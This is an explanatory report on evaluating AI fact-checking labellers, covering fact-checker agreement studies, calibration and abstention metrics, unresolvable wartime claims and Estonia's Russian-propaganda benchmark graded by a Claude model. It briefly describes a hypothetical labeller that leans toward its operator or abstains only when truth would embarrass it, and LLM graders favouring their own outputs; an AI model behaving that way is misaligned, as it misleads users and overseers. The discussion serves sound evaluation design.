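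The largest comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), used software to match claims across 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. It matched 749 of Snopes's claims to claims PolitiFact had also checked. The two organizations gave identical ratings to 521 of these and different ratings to 228. Merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False" still left 193 differences. The researchers then read the 228 cases and sorted them by cause.

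| Why the ratings differed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different parts of the matter | 59 |
| The two claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was over a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and stripped of citizenship. Snopes took him to mean illegal immigrants, and PolitiFact took him to mean any American.

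One conflict in 749 is too low to use as an error rate. Lee and colleagues looked for explanations other than real disagreement only in the 228 pairs whose ratings differed. Since 57 of those pairs turned out not to be the same claim, some of the 521 agreeing pairs were probably mismatches too, because two unrelated claims will often get the same rating when most ratings are "False". The outlets also read each other's work. Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine "Unproven" on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact cited that article when it rated the rumour "False" three days later.

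### Giving fact-checkers the same articles

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by hiring fact-checkers to check the same material. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, gave three experienced freelancers 207 articles that Facebook had selected, partly because its software predicted they might be misleading. The fact-checkers researched each article independently and rated it "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38.

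The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven-point scales for accuracy and related qualities. The average correlation between their scores was 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since the researchers discussed the first 20 articles with the fact-checkers and found that they had reasons for their differences, and a second panel of four journalists agreed with one another only slightly more (0.67). In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers struggled to explain how they get from evidence to a verdict, and some mentioned instinct.

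For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) needed verdicts on articles within a day or two of publication, before fact-checking organisations would normally have covered them. They hired panels of six professionals from national media organisations, who could rate each article "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Agreement among the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, which the researchers called "quite low".

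This disagreement weakened some of the evidence for their main finding, that people who search online about a false article become more likely to believe it. They labeled each article with the panel's most common verdict. When they kept only the false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their verdict, the effect still pointed the same way, but it lost statistical significance in two of four studies on the true-or-false measure.

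Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could stand in for the professionals. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, who saw only an article's headline and opening sentence and did no research. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A group of 8 who could see the publisher's name, or 12 who could not, matched the fact-checkers' average rating about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. (The comparison favours the crowd a little, because an average of three ratings is steadier than a single one.)

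The crowds were less accurate on articles that the professional fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 ranked the true one higher at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74–78% of the time when they had not.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies' unadjusted figures are surprisingly close. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts behind Lim's published study and another study, of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 elections.

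| Who judged | Items compared | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the Washington Post (Lim) | 77 | 64% |
| Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 68% |
| PolitiFact and Snopes (Lee and colleagues) | 749 | 70% |
| Two of the three freelancers, on average (Allen and colleagues) | 207 | 63% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers treat the remaining third. Lim's draft counted some slightly different ratings as opposites, whereas Lee and colleagues discounted nearly all such differences. An earlier study of television advertisements reported high agreement partly because, as Poynter notes, it treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. None of these choices is simply wrong. An evaluator who converts each rating into "flag" or "don't flag" can ignore the difference between "False" and "Pants on Fire", but the difference between "Half True" and "Mostly False"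 may affect whether the labeller gets a point.

Fact-checking organisations and hired panels also judge different claims. An organisation can skip a claim it cannot settle, and two organisations probably choose the same claim most often when it is prominent and plainly wrong. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims, of which only 7,327, about 6%, had been checked by more than one organisation. The hired panels had to judge every article they were given, including many true ones. In the first of Aslett and colleagues' studies, the most common verdict was "true" for 102 articles and "false or misleading" for 37, and 16 remained undetermined.

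The panel figures are therefore a better guide to how reliable labels are for the ordinary claims people put to a chatbot. When two outlets have both chosen to call a claim false, the label is probably more reliable than a kappa of 0.4 suggests.

Disagreement over which claims to check can bias a test even if every verdict is right. For example, if an outlet checks only enemy officials, its verdicts cannot show how a labeller treats falsehoods from the labeller's own operator.

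### What a labeller's score can show

If PolitiFact is right about 90 of 100 claims, a labeller that is right about all 100 will match it on only 90. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that a labeller that is right about only 80 can also match PolitiFact on 90, by repeating all ten of PolitiFact's mistakes and making ten others. A labeller that matches PolitiFact on 95 must have repeated at least five of its mistakes.

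If a second fact-checker is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently, the two will agree on 82% of true-or-false verdicts, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A labeller that matches PolitiFact on 88% exceeds that rate. It may be more accurate than either fact-checker, or it may have picked up PolitiFact's habits, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The score proves some imitation only if it is above 90%, PolitiFact's own accuracy. In practice nobody knows that accuracy, so an evaluator should not treat a score above the fact-checkers' mutual agreement as evidence of better judgement.

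A language model can easily imitate a fact-checker's verdict, because it may have read the fact-check in training or may find it with a search. Medical models also imitate experts. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify brain recordings as normal or abnormal. On recordings that one team had labelled, the models scored above the rate at which experts usually agree with one another. The paper explains that a model can learn to replicate one team's judgement.

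A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can contradict a fact-checker's label for valid reasons. Thibault and colleagues had two people read the reasoning behind 100 answers in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, contradicted a PolitiFact label. They judged the reasoning valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30, though they had at first agreed on only 60% of the cases. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the statement on its own was true, and the text given to the model did not mention the video.

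To test whether a labeller is imitating published verdicts, researchers can hire a second fact-checker to judge the same claims and keep the new verdicts unpublished. If the two fact-checkers are equally good, an accurate labeller should agree with each about equally often. A labeller that matches PolitiFact on 95% of claims and the second fact-checker on 80% has probably learned PolitiFact's verdicts.

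Evaluators often combine several raters' verdicts by majority vote, but Resnick and colleagues usually prefer to score the model against each rater separately and average the results. Their argument applies when raters can legitimately differ, or when a mistake on an obvious claim is worse than one on a borderline claim. They also prove that when a question has one right answer and every mistake does equal harm, no fixed number of raters guarantees the score that the true answers would give. Statistical models of several raters can help, but they need assumptions about how the raters' errors are related.

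Resnick and colleagues also suggest reporting a model's rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of people whose combined judgement outscores the model. An evaluator could then report that the model does about as well as two fact-checkers working together, which is easier to interpret than a figure like 88%.

### Fact-checkers on opposite sides of a war

These studies mostly cover American claims that American fact-checkers judged by similar standards, and none compares fact-checkers on opposite sides of a war. Some of the difficulties they found are likely to be worse in wartime. A claim that combines an event, a culprit and a death toll can easily end up with a rating in the middle of the scale, where Lim found the least agreement. Splitting the claim should help, and so should verdicts written as sentences, like those Full Fact and some other organisations publish, because they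 can specify which part is wrong. Judging claims quickly is also difficult. Aslett and colleagues' panels reached only moderate agreement on fresh news, and Allen and colleagues warn that their results might not hold where facts change quickly.

Overlap will probably shrink too if each side's fact-checkers mostly examine the other side's claims. The few claims that both sides check may then be unusual, such as those based on a recycled photograph that anyone can trace.

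In a war, agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy. PolitiFact and the Post can consult the same public records, but armies control much of the evidence about a battle. Two fact-checkers who both rely on their defence ministry's statements will agree almost perfectly and share all of the ministry's errors, so a high kappa within a state-backed network is little evidence that its verdicts are accurate. Agreement between an Indian and a Pakistani fact-checker is stronger evidence, since their loyalties would lead them to make different mistakes.

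The balanced-crowd method is hard to apply to international disputes. Allen and colleagues could balance their crowd because the United States has two parties of roughly equal size, and they caution that a majority must not be able to certify falsehoods about a minority. A crowd recruited only in Washington or only in Tehran would be lopsided for judging the Minab strike. Recruiting equal numbers from each city would cancel out national bias only if both groups were equally biased, and nobody in either group could work out from a headline whose missile hit the school.

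An evaluator could directly measure how much fact-checkers from opposing sides disagree. For the fighting between India and Pakistan, the evaluator would choose claims by a fixed rule, with equal numbers favouring each country, and give them all to fact-checkers from India, Pakistan and third countries, who would each answer before seeing anyone else's verdict. If two Indian or two Pakistani fact-checkers agreed on 85% of the claims, but an Indian and a Pakistani agreed on only 60%, many of the reference labels would depend on the nationality of the fact-checker who supplied them. The verdicts both sides shared could serve as reference labels, although they would tend to be on the easier claims and would make a labeller look better than it is. On the other claims, the evaluator could score the labeller against each side's fact-checkers separately and publish both results.

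## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Comparing a labeller with fact-checkers tests its verdicts but not its stated confidence, which people also act on. A news editor might run a report labelled true with 95% confidence and hold one labelled true with 60%. This makes sense only if the labeller is right more often at 95% than at 60%.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Write p for the confidence the labeller states in a verdict, and y for the result, which is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it does not. Perfect calibration then means that, at every level of p the labeller uses,

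- average of y over all verdicts with confidence p = p

Checking this takes many verdicts at each level. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, works on any number of claims, even one:

- Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the labeller calls a true report false with 95% confidence, it scores (0.95 − 0)², or 0.90, where the 0 stands for a wrong answer. With 50% confidence, it scores 0.25. Overstating or understating confidence also makes the score worse on average. A labeller that is right about 70% of the time on some kind of claim will average 0.21 if it states 70%, but 0.27 if it states 95% and 0.25 if it states 50%.

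To calculate the expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence and measures how far off each bin is:

- expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For example, a labeller gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%). Another 40 verdicts have 60% confidence, and 30 of them are right (75%). The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.12. If the evaluator had put all 100 verdicts in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both have been 78%, and the error would have been zero. Two published figures are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same bins.

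A labeller can be well calibrated without being useful. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If 70% of claims are false, a labeller that answers "false, 70%" every time has no calibration error, but it gives users no information about any particular claim. Its Brier score would be 0.21, and a labeller that could tell true claims from false ones would get a lower (better) score.

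### A lean that the overall figure hides

Suppose a labeller calls each of 100 claims false with 70% confidence. Later evidence shows that 70 of them are false, so the labeller looks perfectly calibrated. The evaluator then divides the claims by the side they help.

| | Claims | Stated chance of being false | Actually false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-favouring | 50 | 70% | 45 (90%) |
| Opponent-favouring | 50 | 70% | 25 (50%) |
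| All | 100 | 70% | 70 (70%) |

The labeller is 20 points too lenient on claims that help its operator and 20 points too harsh on claims that help the opponent. These errors cancel out when all the claims are pooled, but they still raise the Brier score. A labeller that stated 90% for one group and 50% for the other would have scored 0.17 instead of 0.21. However, someone who saw only the 0.21 could not tell that part of it came from favouritism. Fifty claims a side are enough to detect a lean this large, because the 40-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 16 points. Detecting a ten-point lean would take several hundred claims a side.

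Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within every group on a list, even where the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to scores for how reliable a language model's answers are, with groups such as questions about biology or medicine. For a wartime labeller, the groups would include each side's claims, each language and each kind of claim. Someone has to choose the list, and if an operator left out "claims that help the enemy", its model could meet the requirement and still have the lean shown in the table.

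Evaluators also need the detection and false-alarm rates for each side, because a labeller can be calibrated on both sides without reading the claims. In the invented ministry test, 30% of operator-favouring claims and 60% of opponent-favouring claims were false. A labeller that gave every claim its side's average chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated on both sides. But if it flagged everything above 50%, it would flag every opponent-favouring claim, including the 80 true ones, and miss all 60 false operator-favouring claims.

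### Nine models and 5,000 claims

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of confidence in fact-checking. It started with 302,288 claims rated by 250 fact-checking organisations. Removing duplicates and keeping only claims rated plainly "true" or "false" left 137,393, of which 9% were true. The study used a sample of 5,000 of these, with a deliberately larger share of true claims (2,033 true and 2,967 false), covering 47 languages and 174 organisations.

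The researchers tested nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two models from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. None could search the web. The researchers gave eight of the models each claim with four different prompts. Three were everyday questions in the claim's own language ("Is this true?", "Is this false?" and "Is this true or false?"). The fourth was a long set of English instructions to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer "true" or "false" only when absolutely certain. To save money, they used only the fourth prompt with o1-preview.

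Two people then read each reply to the three everyday questions and marked it "true", "false" or "other", making about 240,000 annotations. They agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.84. "Other" covered refusals, partial verdicts and any hedge, including "probably". Under the fact-checker instructions, the models had to choose one of the three labels themselves.

The researchers measured a model's confidence as the share of claims on which it gave a definite verdict, rather than asking it for a percentage. By this measure, the smaller models were more confident and less accurate. The smallest Llama gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims and was right on around 60% of those. GPT-4o gave definite verdicts on only about 40% of claims but was right on up to 89% of those. The pattern held when the researchers compared accuracy only on claims that every model had answered. The exception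 was o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. It gave definite verdicts on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those.

The gaps were wider outside English. Across the three everyday questions, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict on 48% of English claims, 27% of Portuguese ones and 19% of Hindi ones. The models' average accuracy on the claims they answered was also lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, though by no more than 4.3%. In five of the models, including o1-preview, accuracy was 6% to 12% lower on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North. The share of definite verdicts also fell by 22% to 28% in most of the larger models and by about 12% in the two smaller Llamas.

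The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. The comparison holds only if willingness to answer reflects confidence, but the study's own counts show how much that willingness depends on the wording.

| Model | Definite verdicts, "Is this true?" | Definite verdicts, fact-checker instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (small) | 45% | 98% |
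| Llama 2 7B (small) | 64% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 38% |

The small Mistral model was about as willing as GPT-4o to answer a plain question, but it still answered almost everything when told to answer only if certain. It probably followed the instructions badly, which is a different fault from overrating its own knowledge. The measure also gives no credit for answering "probably false", which a well-calibrated model should often say. Because the larger models were mostly OpenAI's, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of one company's training methods.

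### Measurements on newer models

The models in that study are now well out of date. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each model to give its confidence as a percentage with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

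Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Within each family and generation, the larger model scored better.

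This supports half of what Qazi and colleagues found. Small models are still prone to overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. But the best large models no longer seem especially underconfident, except on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

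Calibration also varies with task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A labeller that is well calibrated when tested on old, well-documented hoaxes may therefore be less well calibrated on claims about a strike that happened that morning.

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fact-check 95 claims on topics such as science, history and common misconceptions. With web search, it got 93 right, and its expected calibration error was about 0.01. These results cannot show how well it would judge claims about a war, because the test was small and most of the claims had settled answers. Neither Yang nor Qazi and colleagues sorted claims by the side they helped.

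Languages other than English remain a weak point, at least for the smaller models that researchers can run themselves. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English, but only 60% of the time in the African languages (chance is 50%). To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Adjusting the stated percentages did not help, because that leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Some of the gap may arise because the questions were harder for the models in those languages, but Grimbly could not tell how much. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that every method it tested was poor at telling true factual statements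 from false ones in languages with little training text, even where calibration looked good.

### Scoring abstention

A labeller that may answer "unresolved" needs at least two figures:

- share answered = definite verdicts ÷ all claims
- accuracy on answered claims = correct definite verdicts ÷ definite verdicts

A labeller can inflate its accuracy by answering only the easiest claims, and it can guess to inflate the share of claims it answers. Qazi and colleagues also report a combined figure that counts every abstention as a success, so a labeller that never answered would score 100% on it.

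Which balance is better depends on how much more harm a wrong verdict does than an abstention. Under the fact-checker instructions, GPT-4o gave roughly 210 wrong verdicts and abstained 3,076 times, while o1-preview gave about 580 wrong verdicts and abstained 1,395 times. Choosing o1-preview means about 365 more errors and 1,681 fewer abstentions, which is worthwhile unless an error does more than four or five times as much harm as an abstention. A ministry deciding whether to accuse a journalist of lying might well consider an error more harmful than that.

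Abstaining can also fail to reduce errors. Yang built a version of the GPT-5.4 fact-checker that could answer "uncertain", which it did on six claims. It made two errors on the other 89, the same number as the version that had to answer every claim.

If a labeller states its confidence in each verdict, the evaluator can plot the whole trade-off between accuracy and abstention by raising a minimum confidence step by step and counting every verdict below it as an abstention. Evaluators should not drop refusals from the Brier score, because a labeller that refuses hard questions would look better calibrated than it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. For a true-or-false claim, the equivalent is 50% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

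An overall test still can't show whether a labeller abstains to protect its operator. For example, the ministry's labeller might abstain only when the correct label would embarrass the ministry, which happens when the ministry's claim is false or the enemy's is true.

| | Claims | Answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-favouring, false | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Operator-favouring, true | 140 | 140 | 100% |
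| Opponent-favouring, false | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Opponent-favouring, true | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% |

If the labeller gets 95% of its answers right, the ministry can report 95% accuracy with 80% of claims answered, which makes the labeller look careful. Dividing the claims by side does not reveal the selective abstention, because the labeller answers exactly 160 of 200 on each side. The evaluator has to divide them by both side and truth. Even then, the ministry could argue that the evidence on the 80 unanswered claims was weaker. The evaluator can test this by comparing claims with equally strong public evidence, or by asking the labeller how likely each unanswered claim is to be false. If it answers "unresolved" but gives a claim a 95% chance of being false, it is not abstaining for lack of evidence.

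A gap can also arise without any such intent. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let image and text classifiers abstain on their least confident answers in five datasets. Average accuracy rose in all five, but in one, a set of photographs that the model classified by hair colour, accuracy fell for the worst-served group. In another, a set of sentence pairs, answering only half the items raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

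The models had learned shortcuts that failed for some groups. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays can learn to rely on the tube that doctors use to drain fluid, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Similarly, a labeller that had learned to associate claims favouring the enemy with falsehood would confidently label the true ones false, and setting a minimum confidence would not filter out those mistakes.

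### Claims that never resolve

All these scores require a reference label, so an evaluator can check calibration only on claims that eventually resolve. Many wartime claims never do, such as the exact death toll at Minab. The claims that resolve are also not a random sample. One video can confirm that a missile hit a building, but a claim that no missile was fired may stay open for years. Fact-checkers narrow the sample further because, as Markowitz and colleagues note, there are many more checkable statements than anyone can check. Qazi and colleagues then removed every claim with a rating such as "partially true" or "lacks context", which probably excluded many of the claims on which confidence is hardest to judge.

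Forecasting researchers have found the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined a test made of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved as "yes" by January 2024 because "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

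Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy is hard during a war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) questioned models about 11 moments in the first days of the Iran war, giving the models only news published up to each moment. They wrote 42 questions that could be checked against later events, but warned that the answer to some might be "not yet" rather than "no". They archived the models' replies so that others could score them later.

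The bias matters most when the operator controls the evidence. In the earlier example, the labeller called 50 operator-favouring claims false with 70% confidence, and 45 of them were false. The ministry releases footage that proves its five true claims but keeps secret the records that would expose the other 45, and journalists disprove only 12 of those. An outside evaluator therefore has 17 resolved claims, of which 12 (71%) are false. The labeller appears almost perfectly calibrated on its operator's claims, although it was 20 points too lenient across all 50.

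The evaluator can guard against this by reporting a range. With 12 claims known to be false, five known to be true and 33 open, between 24% and 90% of the claims are false. That range is too wide to show whether the labeller is calibrated, but reporting it stops the ministry from presenting 71% as proof.

The sample is weaker still when many claims depend on the same assumption. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could bet on one side winning an election and make every other forecast fit that guess, which would give excellent scores half the time. Similarly, a labeller that assumed one government was lying about a strike could be confidently right, or confidently wrong, on 20 claims about it. When calculating a margin of error, the evaluator should treat those 20 claims as closer to one test than to 20.

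A better remedy is to pick some of the open claims at random and pay investigators to settle them. In the ministry example, all 33 open claims are false, so settling even ten would make the leniency hard to miss. Investigators won't be able to settle every claim in the sample. The evaluator should count the unsettled ones as open and not replace them with easier ones.

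## Estonia's propaganda benchmark and the audits of Kremlin claims

Evaluators who can't wait for wartime claims to be settled can test a model on falsehoods that experts have already exposed. Researchers in Estonia did this for Russian propaganda in June 2026. Their benchmark, Propaganda Resistance, is one of six in *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the Institute of the Estonian Language's public ranking of language models. The institute, which the Estonian government funds, worked with Propastop, a blog where volunteers from Estonia's Defence League track propaganda aimed at the country.

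### Fourteen Kremlin narratives

*New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe's flagship AI* (Desmarais, 2026) says the benchmark covers 14 narratives, including the claim that Russia legitimately evacuated Ukrainian children from war zones. The researchers asked 60 models 75 questions about these narratives in Estonian, English and Russian. Some questions were neutral, some assumed the Russian view was true, and some were malicious attempts to make the model produce propaganda. *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* (The Decoder) notes that the models could not search the web, so the test measured only what they had learned in training.

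A grader marked each answer from 1, for repeating the Russian line, to 5, for a balanced response. The benchmark combines the marks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n marks together and takes the nth root, so an occasional terrible answer lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, marks of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.7 but a geometric mean of 2.9.

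Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the June results with 95.2, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Fable 5 was disabled outside the United States at the time, so an Estonian agency could not have used it. The best of four Mistral models ranked 47th, and all four scored below 40%, according to the Financial Times' *Europe’s AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds*. The benchmark has only 14 narratives, so small gaps between neighbouring models mean little, but the gap between Claude and Mistral is too wide to be chance.

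Loaded questions nearly doubled the likelihood of a propaganda-style answer in some cases, according to the Latvian news site BNN's *Pētījums* (2026). The malicious questions matter least when choosing a labeller, because a model that writes a pro-Kremlin article on request may still label that article false. A model that accepts the false premise of a biased question is more worrying, because users who already believe a claim will ask about it that way. A single combined score cannot show which of these weaknesses a model has.

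Some of the narratives are also hard to mark as simply false. One is that the Soviet Union "was a peace-loving victim that selflessly liberated Europe from fascism". Soviet troops did drive German forces out of much of eastern Europe, but few Estonians would accept the claims about motive, since the Soviet Union annexed their country. Another is that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastwards after German reunification. No treaty contained such a promise, but historians still argue over what Western leaders said to Soviet leaders in 1990. An answer that explained all this might get a 5 for balance or lose marks for conceding something to Russia, depending on the grader.

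### An Anthropic model as grader

The grader was a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute calibrated and Propastop's experts validated. Its marks were within one point of the experts' marks 88% to 100% of the time.

That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because two graders who picked marks at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs). The check also cannot detect consistent favouritism. If the grader gave every Claude answer one point too many, its marks would still be within one point of the experts', but a Claude model that deserved a 4 on every answer would get a 5 each time.

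Anthropic's models came first under an Anthropic grader, so the possibility that the grader favored them needs testing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The Decoder's account of the benchmark mentions validation by Propastop's experts but no second grader from another company. A rerun would be fairly cheap. The institute would have another company's model mark the same answers, and have experts mark a sample without knowing which model wrote each one. It would then subtract the expert's score from the grader's for each answer in the sample and average the results separately for Claude and for the other models. If Opus 4.5 scored Claude's answers half a point too high on average and showed no bias on the rest,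 the two averages would differ by half a point.

Favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. Opus 4.5 also gave high marks to the Nvidia and Alibaba models, and NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, has ranked Claude first without using a Claude grader. In August 2025, NewsGuard's staff asked ten chatbots 30 questions each about false claims in the news. Claude repeated the falsehood in 10% of its answers. Mistral's chatbot did so in 36.67%, close to the ten-chatbot average of 35%, although Mistral did very poorly on the Estonian benchmark.

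Mistral replied that the Estonian researchers had examined its "raw models, before they are tuned and controlled by customers", and that its Vibe Work product has filters against disputable sources. The benchmark did test raw models, but the other companies' models also had to answer without search or other tools, and most of them did better. Trabucchi adds in *European AI and the propaganda test* that many users and public systems do not access the models through Mistral's own interface.

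The institute's director, Arvi Tavast, told the Financial Times that many government and security organisations can't use commercial models because of concerns over confidential information. Those organisations are the most likely to download an open model and run it without Mistral's filters. Mistral's finished chatbot, Le Chat, has also done poorly. In April 2026 NewsGuard found that it repeated falsehoods about Russia, Iran and China 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French, according to Desmarais.

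### Claims that a two-sided test would add

Every item in the Estonian benchmark tests resistance to Russia, so a model could score full marks by rejecting anything helpful to Russia, true or false. In the ministry's two-sided table, the benchmark resembles a test of the detection rate on claims that favour the opponent. It does not measure the other three rates.

Some claims that help Russia are true. On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and Ukraine's President Zelensky also blamed Russia. Russia's defence ministry denied responsibility. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably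 caused the explosion, and the Associated Press withdrew its report. In 2023 the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish investigators had reached the same conclusion.

An evaluator who had compiled a list of Kremlin falsehoods on the night of the explosion might well have included the Russian denial. A labeller that accepted the denial would then have been marked wrong, even though the denial was true. The first attribution to Russia was false, but calling it "disinformation" would require evidence that the people who made it knew it was false. The Polish foreign ministry's statement that the missile was "Russian-made" also needs care. Readers could easily have taken it to mean that Russia fired the missile, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies use the same Soviet-designed missiles.

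In a similar case from the first days of the invasion, Zelensky announced that the Ukrainian guards on Snake Island, in the Black Sea, had died defending it, while Russia's defence ministry said they had surrendered. Within days, Ukraine's navy confirmed that they were alive in Russian captivity.

Pairs of opposing claims about the same event make good test material because both claims have the same subject and similar news coverage.

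| Event | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Przewodów, November 2022 | A Ukrainian missile landed there (helps Russia) | A Russian missile landed there (helps Ukraine) |
| Snake Island, February 2022 | The guards were captured (helps Russia) | The guards all died (helps Ukraine) |
| Historic Ukrainian monastery, June 2026 | Russia shelled it (helps Ukraine) | Ukraine bombed it (helps Russia) |

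Suppose an evaluator collects many such pairs and tests two models on them. Model A rejects every claim that helps Russia and accepts every claim that helps Ukraine. Model B weighs the evidence but makes some mistakes.

| Claims, equal numbers of each | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| False, help Russia | 100% | 92% |
| True, help Russia | 0% | 90% |
| False, help Ukraine | 0% | 85% |
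| True, help Ukraine | 100% | 93% |
| All | 50% | 90% |

Model A ranks first on a test made only of false claims that help Russia. Nobody knows whether any of the 60 real models behaves like Model A, because the benchmark doesn't test for it.

The benchmark's makers publicly justify it by citing the threat to Estonia. BNN reports that Krister Kruusma, a researcher at the institute, said Russia systematically tries to distort the data used to train models by producing large amounts of content for web-crawling bots rather than human readers. Kruusma also said that open models are the only option for many institutions but do not yet meet the needs of Estonia's information space. The benchmark helps these institutions choose a model. Because Estonia faces one main source of hostile propaganda and its experts have limited time, it is reasonable for them to focus on Russian claims.

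These are good reasons to test models thoroughly on Russian falsehoods, but they don't justify leaving out true claims. An Estonian official who relied on a labeller that dismissed the correct account of Przewodów would have misunderstood an incident that some people feared would draw NATO into the war.

A stronger objection is that a two-sided test would encourage false balance, which means treating both sides' claims as equally credible. *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of chatbots by Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), warns that false balance can undermine facts, especially in coverage of mass violence. But a two-sided test rewards a model for accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, so a model that gave equal credence to both sides' accounts of Bucha would lose marks. The evaluator can also include equal numbers of claims from each side without implying that both sides lie equally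 often, because the model's error rate on each group of claims does not depend on how common those claims are in real life.

### Failure rates from 5% to 71%

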